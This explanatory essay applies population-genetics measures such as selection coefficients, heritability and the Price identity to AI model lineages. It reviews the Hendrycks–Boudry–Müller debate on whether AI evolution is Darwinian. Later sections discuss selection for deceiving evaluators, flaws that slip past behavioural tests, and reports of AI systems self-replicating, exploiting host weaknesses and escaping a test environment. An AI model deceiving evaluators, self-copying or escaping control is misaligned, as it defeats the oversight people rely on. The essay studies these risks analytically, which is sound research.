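# Estimating fitness and selection from observed AI ecosystems

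## Selection coefficients, heritability and transmission rates

Biologists study natural selection largely by tracking the share of a population that carries a variant and comparing parents with their offspring. From these data they estimate how strongly selection acts and how much of its effect reaches the next generation. In recent years, several researchers have argued that natural selection will also shape AI. Companies, developers and users copy some AI systems more than others, and new systems resemble the ones they came from, so traits that attract copying should become common. If they are right, researchers should be able to measure this selection from market shares, download counts and records of which model came from which.

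The best-known version of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It rests on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin formulated for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones (Hendrycks calls this retention), and different variants propagate at different rates. Hendrycks treats each condition as either met or unmet. Any similarity between one system and the next counts as retention, so even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because developers reuse architectures and datasets. A new model that keeps nine tenths of what set its source apart meets this condition, and so does one that keeps a fiftieth, although equally strong selection would change a population 45 times as fast in the first case. Hendrycks does write in an appendix that the conditions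 make the risk "a question of degree", and that anyone who thinks selection will be weak must argue for slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. The paper also gives rough figures for speed: future AIs might undergo thousands of changes an hour, and millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. It does not estimate how much faster one variant spreads than another, or how closely successors resemble their sources.

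A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, asked for an actual model in place of verbal argument. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich answered Hendrycks with a comparison to domestication. The dispute resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry objected that they overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle and to the converging "intuition" of experts, neither of which is a measurement. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) raises a similar concern about measurement, arguing that regulators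 cannot act on the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without measurable thresholds, and that developers should keep lineage records of prompts, adapters, merges and reward models.

At least one paper, *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026), attempts to quantify the effects of design changes in AI. It collects 935 results from ablations, experiments that remove or alter one component of a system to see what difference it makes, and compares them with the effects of mutations in organisms. About 13% of the changes in AI were beneficial, against 1–6% in the organisms. These results show how much design changes help or hurt, but not how many successors the improved designs had.

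### How AI models leave successors

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. People make derivatives of these models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples), merging their weights with another model's, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, or attaching a small add-on called an adapter. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), without needing the teacher's weights. The lecture slides *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) similarly sort the ways new models retain features of earlier ones into copying, modification and imitation.

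### The selection coefficient

Take two competing types, where a type is any class of AI systems whose share one can follow, such as a model family, a version or a prompt variant. Write p₁ and p₂ for their shares. The selection coefficient s is the change in the logarithm of their ratio per unit of time:

s = [ln(p₁/p₂) at the end − ln(p₁/p₂) at the start] / t

Here ln is the natural logarithm and t is the time between the two observations. Each type's share at two dates is enough for an estimate, but with a longer series one would fit a line to ln(p₁/p₂) over time and take its slope. If only two types exist, p₂ is 1 − p₁, and ln(p₁/p₂) is the log-odds of the first type.

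The method uses a logarithm because copying compounds. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, describes the standard experiment, in which researchers grow two bacterial strains together in one medium and count both at intervals. If one strain has a relative fitness of 1 + s, the ratio of its count to the other's multiplies by 1 + s every generation. The logarithm of that ratio therefore follows a straight line, whose slope is close to s when s is small. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* applies the method to competing cell lines. For continuous growth, it gives s = r₁ − r₂ when two types grow exponentially at rates r₁ and r₂ and do not interact.

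The selection coefficient s depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so a model family can gain users every month and still have a negative s because a rival gains them faster. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns against the common practice of dividing the growth rates instead. A pair of families growing at 0.5 and 0.1 per quarter has an s of 0.4, as does a pair growing at 2.4 and 2.0, so shares shift at the same pace in both pairs. The ratios, 5 and 1.2, would wrongly suggest that selection is much stronger in the first pair.

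In a hypothetical case, two model families start a quarter with equal shares and end it at 60:40. The logarithm of the ratio goes from ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so s is about 0.41 per quarter. If s stays constant, the leading family reaches 69% after the second quarter, 77% after the third and 84% after the fourth, following the S-shaped logistic curve that a constant s produces. A newcomer with 1% of the market and the same s would reach only 1.5% in its first quarter. Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the share rises by ten percentage points in one and half a point in the other, which is the practical reason for working with log-odds instead of raw shares.

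For scale, Valaška and Boďová (2026), in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition*, fitted such slopes to coronavirus variants in the United Kingdom and got 0.107 per day for Delta replacing Alpha and 0.237 per day for Omicron BA.1 replacing Delta. The invented family's slope of 0.41 per quarter is about 0.0045 per day, roughly 1/24 of Delta's.

Because s is a rate per unit of time, Chevin multiplies it by the generation time to compare selection in fast and slow breeders. For AI, the result depends on what counts as a generation. If a family's next version arrives every six months, 0.41 per quarter becomes 0.81 per generation; if developers release new derivatives every month, it becomes 0.14. Hendrycks argues that AI will evolve quickly because its generations are short. A per-quarter figure already includes that effect, and converting it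 to a per-generation figure removes it.

The selection coefficient s can also change with the size of the whole population or with how common a type already is, and then the fitted slope is an average over the period observed. Valaška and Boďová show that a straight line can fit well and still have a badly wrong slope when growth rates are changing and the two types are recorded after different delays. The estimate may depend on whether success is measured by downloads, derivative models, tokens served or revenue. Chance alone also moves shares to some extent, an effect known as random drift.

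### Heritability and the breeder's equation

A selection coefficient describes types. To predict what happens to a trait, one needs to know how far differences among parents carry over to their offspring. Animal and plant breeders have long used a short formula for this:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the mean trait value of the selected parents minus the mean of all candidates. R, the response, is the change in the mean from the parents' generation to the offspring's. The heritability, h², tells how strongly differences among parents predict differences among offspring. (The superscript is a historical notation; h² is the heritability itself, and one does not square it again.)

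Estimating heritability (h²) requires trait values for parents and their offspring. For AI models, the natural method is to plot each derivative's score against its source's score and take the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 0.4 means that when two sources' scores differ by 0.10, their derivatives' scores differ by 0.04 on average. In sexual species, the slope on a single parent understates heritability because each parent supplies only half the genes. A fine-tuned model with one source needs no such correction. For a merged model, one would use a suitably weighted average of the sources' scores.

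The invented models vary in caution, scored from 0 to 1 as the share of dangerous requests that a model declines. The mean over all models is 0.50, and the models that developers choose to build on average 0.60, so S is 0.10. With a heritability of 0.4, the predicted response is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the next generation should average 0.54. The other 0.06 is lost because part of what made the chosen models score high was not passed on. In *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, Queller (2017) attributes this shortfall in biology to recombination with less extreme mates and to environmental effects that offspring do not generally inherit. In a model, the counterpart might be the original company's standing instructions to it, or luck on the test.

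The regression slope can also be too high. Two successive models from one company resemble each other partly because the same people trained both on similar data, and a regression cannot separate this from resemblance due to copied weights. It is debatable whether the two should be separated. Hendrycks counts reused datasets as a form of retention, but someone studying what survives when a stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model would want to exclude them.

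### Transmission rates and the Price identity

The transmission rate is the probability that a derived model has a given trait of its source. For a trait that comes in degrees, it is the fraction of the trait's strength that carries over. Estimating it requires known pairs of source and derived models, with both tested for the trait.

The transmission rate is easy to confuse with heritability. Suppose 70 of 100 derivatives of models with some trait also show it, and so do 30 of 100 derivatives of models without it. The transmission rate is 0.70. Heritability, estimated as the slope from regressing derivatives on their sources, is the difference between the two proportions, 0.40, because 30% of derivatives would apparently have had the trait anyway. If every source has the trait, the slope is undefined because the sources don't differ, though the transmission rate may well be 100%.

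Selection and transmission come together in an identity that the theorist George Price published in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄

In this equation, z is a parent's trait value, z̄ is the mean of z over all parents, and Δz̄ is the change in that mean by the next generation. The number of offspring a parent leaves is w, with mean w̄. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. δ is the mean trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value, and E is the mean over all parents. The term containing Cov(w, z) is selection, and the term containing δ is transmission. The equation follows because the offspring mean is E[w(z + δ)]/w̄, and subtracting z̄ and rearranging gives the two terms. Queller ranks the equation above every other theorem of evolution because it requires almost no assumptions and applies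 to anything that one can trace from one time to the next.

In the invented example, the selection term S is 0.10 and the transmission term is −0.06, which again sum to 0.04. The identity also accounts for transmission bias, a consistent change between parent and offspring that occurs without selection, which the breeder's equation leaves out. Suppose fine-tuning lowers caution by a further 0.05 in every derivative, whatever its source. The heritability stays at 0.4, since lowering every point by the same amount does not change the slope of the line, but the mean now changes by 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so caution declines even though developers prefer to copy cautious models.

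*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a reason to keep the transmission term when studying AI, although biologists often treat it as negligible once they have allowed for heritability. In Harris's theoretical model, humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, which determines w, while the systems themselves design those descendants, which determines δ. A designed successor may have little in common with its parent after a single generation, so the transmission term can be as large as the selection term or larger, and mean fitness need not rise. Harris gets fitness to settle at the highest reachable value only by assuming that it has an upper bound and that every system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. Much of the result therefore depends on how faithful the copying is, which is an empirical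 question.

### What a growing share leaves open

If the family that went from 50% to 60% is the more cautious of the two, caution may not explain the rise, because that family may also be cheaper, faster, or the default in a popular product. With only two families, every trait on which they differ fits the shift in shares equally well. The stricter conditions that Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith address this by requiring that the trait itself cause part of its covariance with propagation. Strictly, 0.41 is only the slope of a log-ratio until someone shows that heritable differences caused the shift.

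The breeder's equation has the same weakness. Queller's derivation assumes that, after accounting for the measured trait, the heritable part of that trait has no further relation to success. If cautious models spread because they are cheap, and the two traits are inherited together, this assumption fails and the prediction can be wrong. The usual remedy is to regress success on several traits at once, so that each coefficient measures one trait's relation to success with the others held constant. This requires many types with different combinations of traits, or an experiment that varies one trait alone.

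The formula for s also leaves out inheritance, since it has no term for parents or offspring. The family's share may have grown because more people ran the same unmodified model. Each exact copy keeps its caution, so the average system in use does become more cautious, but the models that developers build next may not be. If fine-tuning erases whatever set the family apart, h² is zero, and the family could reach 84% of the market without its derivatives being any more cautious than its rival's. The trait can also spread while the family's share falls, because a rival that distils the family's outputs may acquire its caution while taking its customers.

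## What fitness means when people and firms do the copying

Every estimate of s begins with a count. A biologist comparing two strains of bacteria counts cells, but someone comparing two AI models could count several things. One model may have a million identical copies of its weights, thousands of processes running on a company's servers and a few hundred other models derived from it. Each count gives the model a different share, and may give it a different s.

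### Births, deaths and offspring

Biologists have the same difficulty with plants that spread by runners, with colonies and with viruses. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, starts from an everyday idea of reproduction in which a new individual comes into existence, one or more specific earlier individuals are mainly responsible for it, and parent and offspring are of the same kind, broadly understood. This idea is not limited to organisms, and for AI it gives roughly the following.

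| Unit | Birth | Death | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Someone saves a copy | Someone deletes the copy | Exact copies, and files made from it by fine-tuning, merging or compression |
| Model version | A developer finishes or releases it | The provider withdraws it, or nobody runs it any more | Derivatives, distilled students, perhaps the next version |
| Model family | The first version appears | The last version goes out of use | A new family that another developer splits off |
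| Running instance (weights loaded on a server and answering requests) | A server starts it | The server stops it | Usually none |
| System prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) | Someone writes or edits it | The last product drops it | Copied and reworded prompts |

Copying a weight file raises the old question of where growth ends and reproduction begins. Hundreds of apparently separate aspen trees can be shoots from one root system, and some botanists count all the genetically identical shoots as a single large individual. Godfrey-Smith rejects this as a general rule, because bacteria in a dish divide without any genetic change and still evolve. On his account, we need only know which individual came from which and roughly where each one ends. A downloaded copy of a weight file is then a new individual, even though it is identical to the original. But identical copies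 have no differences to pass on, so selection can only favour their whole type over other types. Download counts therefore show how common a type is becoming, while derivative counts show how many new variants it produces.

Versions and families are harder cases. When a company trains its next model from scratch, the new model inherits no weights from the old one and may owe as much to rivals' published methods as to its predecessor. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as showing "persistence without descent": developers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but nothing reproduces independently. This description suits a commercial service in which each version replaces the last, but it suits open-weight models less well, since many developers make derivatives of the same source, and these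 coexist and have derivatives of their own. One can track a family's market share without settling whether the family reproduces, much as one can track the size of a buffalo herd. Heritability, however, has to be estimated from versions or derivatives because it requires parents and offspring.

When a server stops a running instance, whatever the instance has picked up is normally lost. The exceptions are agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and can save notes for later. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an experiment in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. By Godfrey-Smith's test, this is change within one individual, and it becomes reproduction when someone, or the agent itself, starts another agent from the edited material. A developer can also move a prompt from one model to another, so the prompt and weights in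 one product may have different ancestries, much as the mitochondria in a cell multiply on a partly separate schedule from its nuclear genes.

### Reproduction by outside machinery

AI models can count as reproducers, and be subject to selection, even though people and computers copy them. The online essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises Godfrey-Smith's three types of reproducer: simple reproducers, such as bacteria, use their own machinery; collective reproducers, such as animals, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce; and scaffolded reproducers, such as genes and viruses, rely on machinery that belongs to something else. Model weights are scaffolded because they need storage, processors and usually a person who wants a copy. Viruses depend just as much on a host cell, and they evolve quickly.

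Reproduction does not require material to pass from parent to offspring. An infected cell builds each new retrovirus, and the parent virus contributes only the sequence. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews named after Godfrey-Smith's book, includes a more extravagant case that Daniel Dennett put to Godfrey-Smith. A couple have their genomes sequenced, a computer shuffles the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child would be the couple's offspring, but the two philosophers disagreed about why. Dennett took the case to show that inheritance is the transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith thought it enough that structure in the parents reappears in the child by some causal route. On either view, a copied or fine-tuned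 weight file has a parent.

Distillation, in which a developer trains an existing model on another model's outputs, is less clearly a case of reproduction. The student already has weights and acquires some of the teacher's behaviour. Similarly, a prion is a misfolded protein that passes on only its shape, by making existing proteins of the same kind fold as it does, and Godfrey-Smith finds it "very dubious as a case of reproduction". When the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome, Godfrey-Smith remarked to Dennett that it had a "formal parent" and a "material parent". The student also has one source for its weights and another for part of its behaviour, so a record that lists only the source of the weights will show no offspring for the teacher.

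Companies borrow from competitors and from older products, so lines of descent tangle. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich give this mixing as one reason to doubt that AI evolution is Darwinian in the usual sense, and they think natural selection explains less when it happens. Bacteria also swap genes across lineages, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and still evolve by selection. Mixing does make fitness harder to measure. If a model draws on five sources, w in the Price identity is undefined until one decides what fraction of an offspring to credit to each source.

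### Choosing a fitness measure

A fitness measure is the quantity one counts as a type's success. For AI, it could be derivatives, downloads, tokens served (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), revenue or time in service. Each can rise for reasons that have little to do with the others. An automated system that fetches a file every night adds thirty downloads a month without adding a user. A model that writes longer answers serves more tokens to the same customers. A price cut can raise use and lower revenue. An old model may stay in a bank's software for years although nobody builds on it, so it persists without replicating. In Dennett and colleagues, Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith paid too little attention to the range of cases between persistence and replication.

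Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model called Standard, and someone else compresses it into Compact, which runs on a laptop. The figures in this example are invented.

| Model | Downloads, first quarter | Downloads, second quarter | New derivatives, first quarter | New derivatives, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 900,000 | 1,200,000 | 15 | 12 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 400,000 | 160 | 192 |

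Compact leads Standard in downloads, and its lead is growing. The logarithm of the download ratio rises from ln(2.25) = 0.81 to ln(3) = 1.10, so s is 0.29 per quarter in Compact's favour. Compact is far behind in derivatives, where s is −0.41. Both figures are correct, and they differ because people who want to run a model choose Compact, while people who want to modify one go back to the uncompressed original. Real open-weight models also rank differently by downloads than by tokens served.

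Abrams (2009) argues that we can compare organisms' fitness only relative to a stated evolutionary effect. The same rule helps with AI models. Someone asking what behaviour users will meet next year should count tokens served, and someone asking which traits the next generation of models will inherit should count derivatives. It would be a mistake to average the two into an overall fitness of −0.06, because nobody's decision depends on that average.

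Cumulative downloads can never fall and respond slowly to change, so they need particular care. Suppose two models have a million downloads each and have recently been gaining 100,000 a quarter. One then gains 300,000 the next quarter while the other still gains 100,000. Calculated from quarterly downloads, s is ln(3) = 1.10, but from cumulative downloads it is ln(1.3/1.1) = 0.17, because the earlier downloads dilute the new preference.

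### Realised, expected and long-run success

*The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Mills and Beatty, 1979) proposes that fitness is a propensity, a disposition to leave offspring with certain probabilities. It is usually calculated by multiplying each possible number of offspring by its probability and adding up the results. The number of offspring observed is then evidence of fitness, though random drift can make it differ from the fitness value. If fitness instead meant the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, "the fittest leave most offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing, and it would be impossible to say that a less fit type won by luck.

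The quality of that evidence depends on how many people decide. Suppose 1,000 developers each have an independent 3% chance of building one derivative of a model. The expected number of derivatives is 30, and the actual number will be between 20 and 40 about 95% of the time. Now suppose one large company has a 3% chance of adopting the model and, if it does, makes 1,000 derivatives. The expected number is still 30, but the actual number is zero 97% of the time. In this second case, a researcher who observes zero derivatives has learned little about the model's propensity, and one who observes 1,000 will overestimate it more than thirtyfold. Decisions about commercial models tend to resemble the second case. When a single company releases and later retires a version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, each decision happens once, so even a large amount of usage data gives a researcher only one observation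 of it.

The length of time over which offspring are counted also matters. Beatty and Finsen (the Mills of the earlier paper) later questioned whether expected offspring in the next generation is the right quantity, and Sober (2001) discusses the same question. Biologists who study sex ratios, for example, have to count grandoffspring. The same applies to AI. In the quarter when Compact has three times Standard's downloads, Standard has sixteen times as many new derivatives, and if those derivatives have successors, most later models will descend from Standard.

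Harris defines the long-run quantity mathematically and calls it the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A geometric mean is appropriate because growth multiplies. A lineage that triples and then shrinks to a third is back where it started, although the ordinary average of 3 and ⅓ is 1.67. Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation the first lineage is twice as large as the second. They are equal after two generations, and after four the first has 4 descendants and the second has 16. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on this exponent, so selecting the program with the highest immediate fitness can be a mistake even by the selector's own standard.

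### A chain of decisions

A model's offspring come from decisions that different people make for different reasons. A firm decides whether to release the model and when to retire it, developers decide whether to build on it, and users decide whether to keep using what the developers built. If the fitness measure is the number of derivatives still in use after a year, then

w = a × b × c

where a is the probability that the firm releases the model and leaves it available, b is the expected number of derivatives of an available model, and c is the fraction of those derivatives still in use after a year.

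Consider a strict model, which declines many requests, and a permissive one, which declines few:

| Model | a | b | c | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 0.5 | 40 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Strict | 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every stage selects on strictness, but the effects cancel, so both models have an expected fitness of 2 and w alone shows no sign of selection. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the permissive model's advantage is −0.69 at the firm, +2.30 among developers and −1.61 among users, which adds up to zero. If the firm stopped holding back permissive models, a would be 1.0 for both and the total would become +0.69. That change could be predicted from the separate stages but not from the total alone.

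The multiplication is valid as long as each factor is conditional on the stage before it. But users judge the derivative, which may no longer have the source's trait. Suppose fine-tuning removes the strictness and users then keep the derivatives because they are fast. Crediting c to the strict source would make strictness look useful even though nobody using the derivatives encountered it. Separating selection from transmission requires measuring the trait again in the derivatives.

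In *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that firms may select for docile models, but the platforms that deploy them may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers select for offensive capability, so later stages can bring back traits that the firm had bred out. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the point about stages but denies that any of this is blind evolution, because people choose traits they value at every stage. The two sides could accept the same values of a, b and c and still disagree about what sort of process produced them.

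### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they argue in *The Selfish Machine* that a population can meet them and still be only marginally Darwinian. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations differ by degree along several scales, such as how faithfully they copy, how smoothly fitness changes as designs change, and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of on accident. They consider the most important scale to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. AI engineers choose which variations to try, often change many things at once, and have some idea of what the changes will do.

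Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that criterion, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discontinue. Boudry and Friederich think this undermines Hendrycks's prediction that selection will produce selfish AI. His reason is that selection has usually produced selfish organisms, but that pattern comes from selection without a breeder. Dog breeders prevented aggressive animals from reproducing, and many breeds became gentle. The same theory predicts fighting dogs where breeders want them, and Boudry and Friederich say that a domesticated AI, such as a weapon, can be dangerous.

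Competition between breeders need not change this. Aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, which they attribute to passengers, regulators and courts penalising accidents. They concede that AI has many more uses, and therefore many more ways to fail, and that its makers understand it less well than engineers understand a reactor. But people bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what genes were, and although a potato variety occasionally turned poisonous, they were still selecting for what they wanted to eat.

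Boudry argues that the comparison with domestication still applies to open-weight models, even though nobody controls all the copying, because domestication normally worked that way. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and breeds without a central programme. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should pull AI in many directions, which makes it less likely that all lineages converge on one dangerous type. That holds if their tastes differ, but if nearly all of them want more capable models, the lineages will converge on capability and whatever comes with it.

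### The case that breeding erodes control

Müller and colleagues make that last possibility central to their case. Their "breeder" scenario overlaps largely with domestication, and they worry about the trait being selected. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers, by contrast, select for performance on benchmarks, a proxy for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control animals. Successful selection therefore reduces the developers' cognitive advantage over the AI.

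Unless human control over AI reproduction is perfect, it also acts as a selection pressure, favouring systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The authors therefore want the reproduction of AI to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

Boudry offers chess as a counterexample. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and programs that beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. The comparison is less reassuring for agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and operates other computers can use its abilities on the systems meant to restrain it. Boudry also argues that capability brings no desire to escape, but the argument in *Evolvable AI* doesn't depend on such a desire. It requires only that variants that get past a check are copied more often.

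Harris shows how this can happen even if humans keep full control of reproduction. In his model, if AI systems get some of the computing power humans allocate through real capability and some by deceiving the evaluators, evolution selects for both capability and deception. He suggests allocating resources by objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement.

Boudry expects deception to lower fitness because laboratories retrain models they catch deceiving. Whether it does depends on how often laboratories detect the deception. If a model that deceives undetected leaves 10% more descendants than an honest one, and a model that is caught leaves none, deception raises expected fitness whenever the chance of detection is below 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Neither side estimates that chance.

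### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS printed a short version of Boudry's criticism with a reply from Müller and colleagues dated 2 July 2026. Besides appealing to precaution, they argue that evaluators will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour (its "phenotype"), because they cannot read its dispositions from its weights, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million runs. In 10,000 test runs, evaluators have a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. If they see none, the flaw doesn't affect which model they choose, and it spreads along with the traits they chose the model for.

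Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always chose dogs by looks and behaviour, without knowing their genes. That is true, but the number of copies matters. A hidden flaw in one dog affects one household, whereas a model that fails once in a million runs and handles a billion requests a day will fail about a thousand times a day.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues hold that deception, whether it evolved or emerged in training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry argues that deception in the biological sense requires a feedback loop in which the deceiver's own reproduction depends on the outcome, and that a deployed language model's reproduction does not. His argument fits a single conversation well but is less certain over several releases, because a version that pleases users by misleading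 them may keep more users, and the developer may build the next version on it. Boudry himself writes that market pressure has made models sycophantic, which looks like such a loop.

Müller and colleagues and Boudry disagree less about open release than their tone suggests. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but makes their "ecosystem" scenario of uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry considers it plausible that some AI will eventually "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. A reader commenting on his essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site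 where developers share models. An escape puts an agent beyond human control for a time, but selection in the wild would also require the agent to leave copies that differ from one another and keep copying themselves.

### What the dispute changes in the estimate

The formula for s is the same whether a careful breeder or an indifferent environment changed the shares. *The Selfish Machine* says more generally that human intentions make no difference to whether natural selection occurs. The breeder's equation was a tool for human-directed selection from the start. So people who see the process as breeding and people who see it as natural selection can both accept a correctly measured s, and a large s is not evidence for either view.

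Extending a fitted slope into the next year assumes that whatever favoured one type will continue to favour it. This assumption is often reasonable for a while when thousands of developers choose independently. If one firm makes the choice, however, a new policy can reverse the selection coefficient s overnight, and the firm's announced plans may be the best guide to next year's value. If copying ever escaped human control, announced plans would no longer help predict s, and download counts and sales figures would leave out many of the copies.

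A better test of the dispute would be to measure how capability and controllability vary together. When breeders select on one trait, traits inherited along with it change too. Suppose each inherited gain of 0.10 in capability comes with an inherited loss of 0.02 in controllability. Selection that raises capability by 0.30 will then lower controllability by 0.06, although nobody selected against it. Müller and colleagues' argument implies that this relationship is negative. Boudry's implies that it is near zero or positive, and he cites the commentator Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on alignment tests. Such scores show, as Boudry argues, that laboratories are also selecting for alignment, but not what selection for capability does when that effort is absent, as it may be when strangers modify a downloaded model.

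To study this, researchers need to know which system came from which. Rana and Singh, writing in PNAS on 10 July 2026, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would look for five properties in a deployed system:

- the ability to replicate or start new instances by itself
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist and pass to later versions
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
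- selection pressure from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, sales or survival
- access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or other parts of the outside world

The proposed lineage records from developers of high-impact agents would also cover memory states, tool libraries and deployment settings. Before release, developers would have to meet conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, revocable agent variants, and shutdown tests specified in advance.

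Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are yes-or-no prohibitions, and they give no level of heritability or selection at which a system becomes too evolvable. An ordinary chatbot family already shows several of the five properties to some degree. The proposed lineage records are more useful for estimating selection, because they would supply the parent-offspring pairs needed to estimate heritability and transmission rates. The records would have to include the variants that developers tried and abandoned, because nobody can calculate the selection differential without them.

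## Estimating selection from changing shares of virus variants and word forms

Researchers need only shares at different dates to estimate a selection coefficient, so they can try it even where nobody has recorded descent. They have often done this for variants of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, which laboratories counted by the million during the pandemic, and for competing word forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They could check the virus estimates against later counts. Word forms are more like AI because people copy them, but it is often unclear whether anything beyond chance changed their shares.

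### Growth advantages

The log-ratio formula compares two types, but several virus variants usually circulate at once. Epidemiologists fit them all together with multinomial logistic regression, which gives variant v the following share at time t:

f_v(t) = exp(α_v + δ_v t) / Σ_u exp(α_u + δ_u t)

Here α_v sets the variant's starting share and δ_v is its growth rate. The sum runs over all variants, so the shares add up to 1. Fitting the model means finding the values of α and δ that make the observed counts most probable, so a day with 500 samples has more influence on the fit than a day with five. Adding the same amount to every δ leaves the shares unchanged, so one variant serves as a reference with δ = 0. The difference between any two δ values is the selection coefficient s for that pair.

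Suppose three AI families start with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market and have δ values of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 per quarter. Over the next three quarters, the middle family's share rises from 30% to 30.6%, returns to 30.0% and then falls to 28.1%, although its δ never changes. It gains share while the slowest family is large, then loses share as the fastest family grows. Someone who tracked only the middle family would wrongly conclude that it had become less attractive.

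Epidemiologists often convert δ into a growth advantage, exp(δτ), where τ is the generation time, the interval between one infection and the next. With Delta's slope of 0.107 per day and a generation time of five days, the growth advantage over Alpha would be 1.71, so each Delta case would cause 71% more new cases than an Alpha case. AI has no agreed generation time, which is a reason to report δ without converting it.

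Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested how well such fits predict. For each of eight countries, they forecast variant shares 30 days ahead from 24 dates in 2022, using only the virus sequences available on each date. They compared these forecasts with a naive one that carried forward the average of the latest seven days with data. The table gives the errors for four of the countries, in percentage points.

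| Country | Median error, regression | Median error, naive | Mean error, regression | Mean error, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| South Africa | 1.6 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Vietnam | 1.1 | 32.1 | 11.6 | 33.2 |

The means are much larger than the medians because most forecasts were close and a few were far off. The medians probably make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, since each error is an average over all variants, including some that had almost vanished and were easy to predict. Estimates for a new variant changed sharply during its first one to three weeks, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Collecting 200 sequences a week removed most of the avoidable error, and collecting more than 1,000 reduced it little further.

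The models' 95% ranges were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequencing, they contained the later share less than half the time. Abousamra and colleagues suggest that this happened because the counts varied more than independent sampling would produce and because the variants' advantages changed as they evolved. The models also cannot forecast variants that do not yet exist, just as a forecast of AI market shares would miss any AI model not yet released.

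### Random drift and independent choosers

In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of random drift, a population of N individuals replaces itself at each step, and each new individual independently copies a random member of the previous population. A type with share p has an expected share of p at the next step, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). At a share of 0.2, chance typically moves the share by about 0.04 per step when 100 individuals copy independently, and by 0.0004 when a million do.

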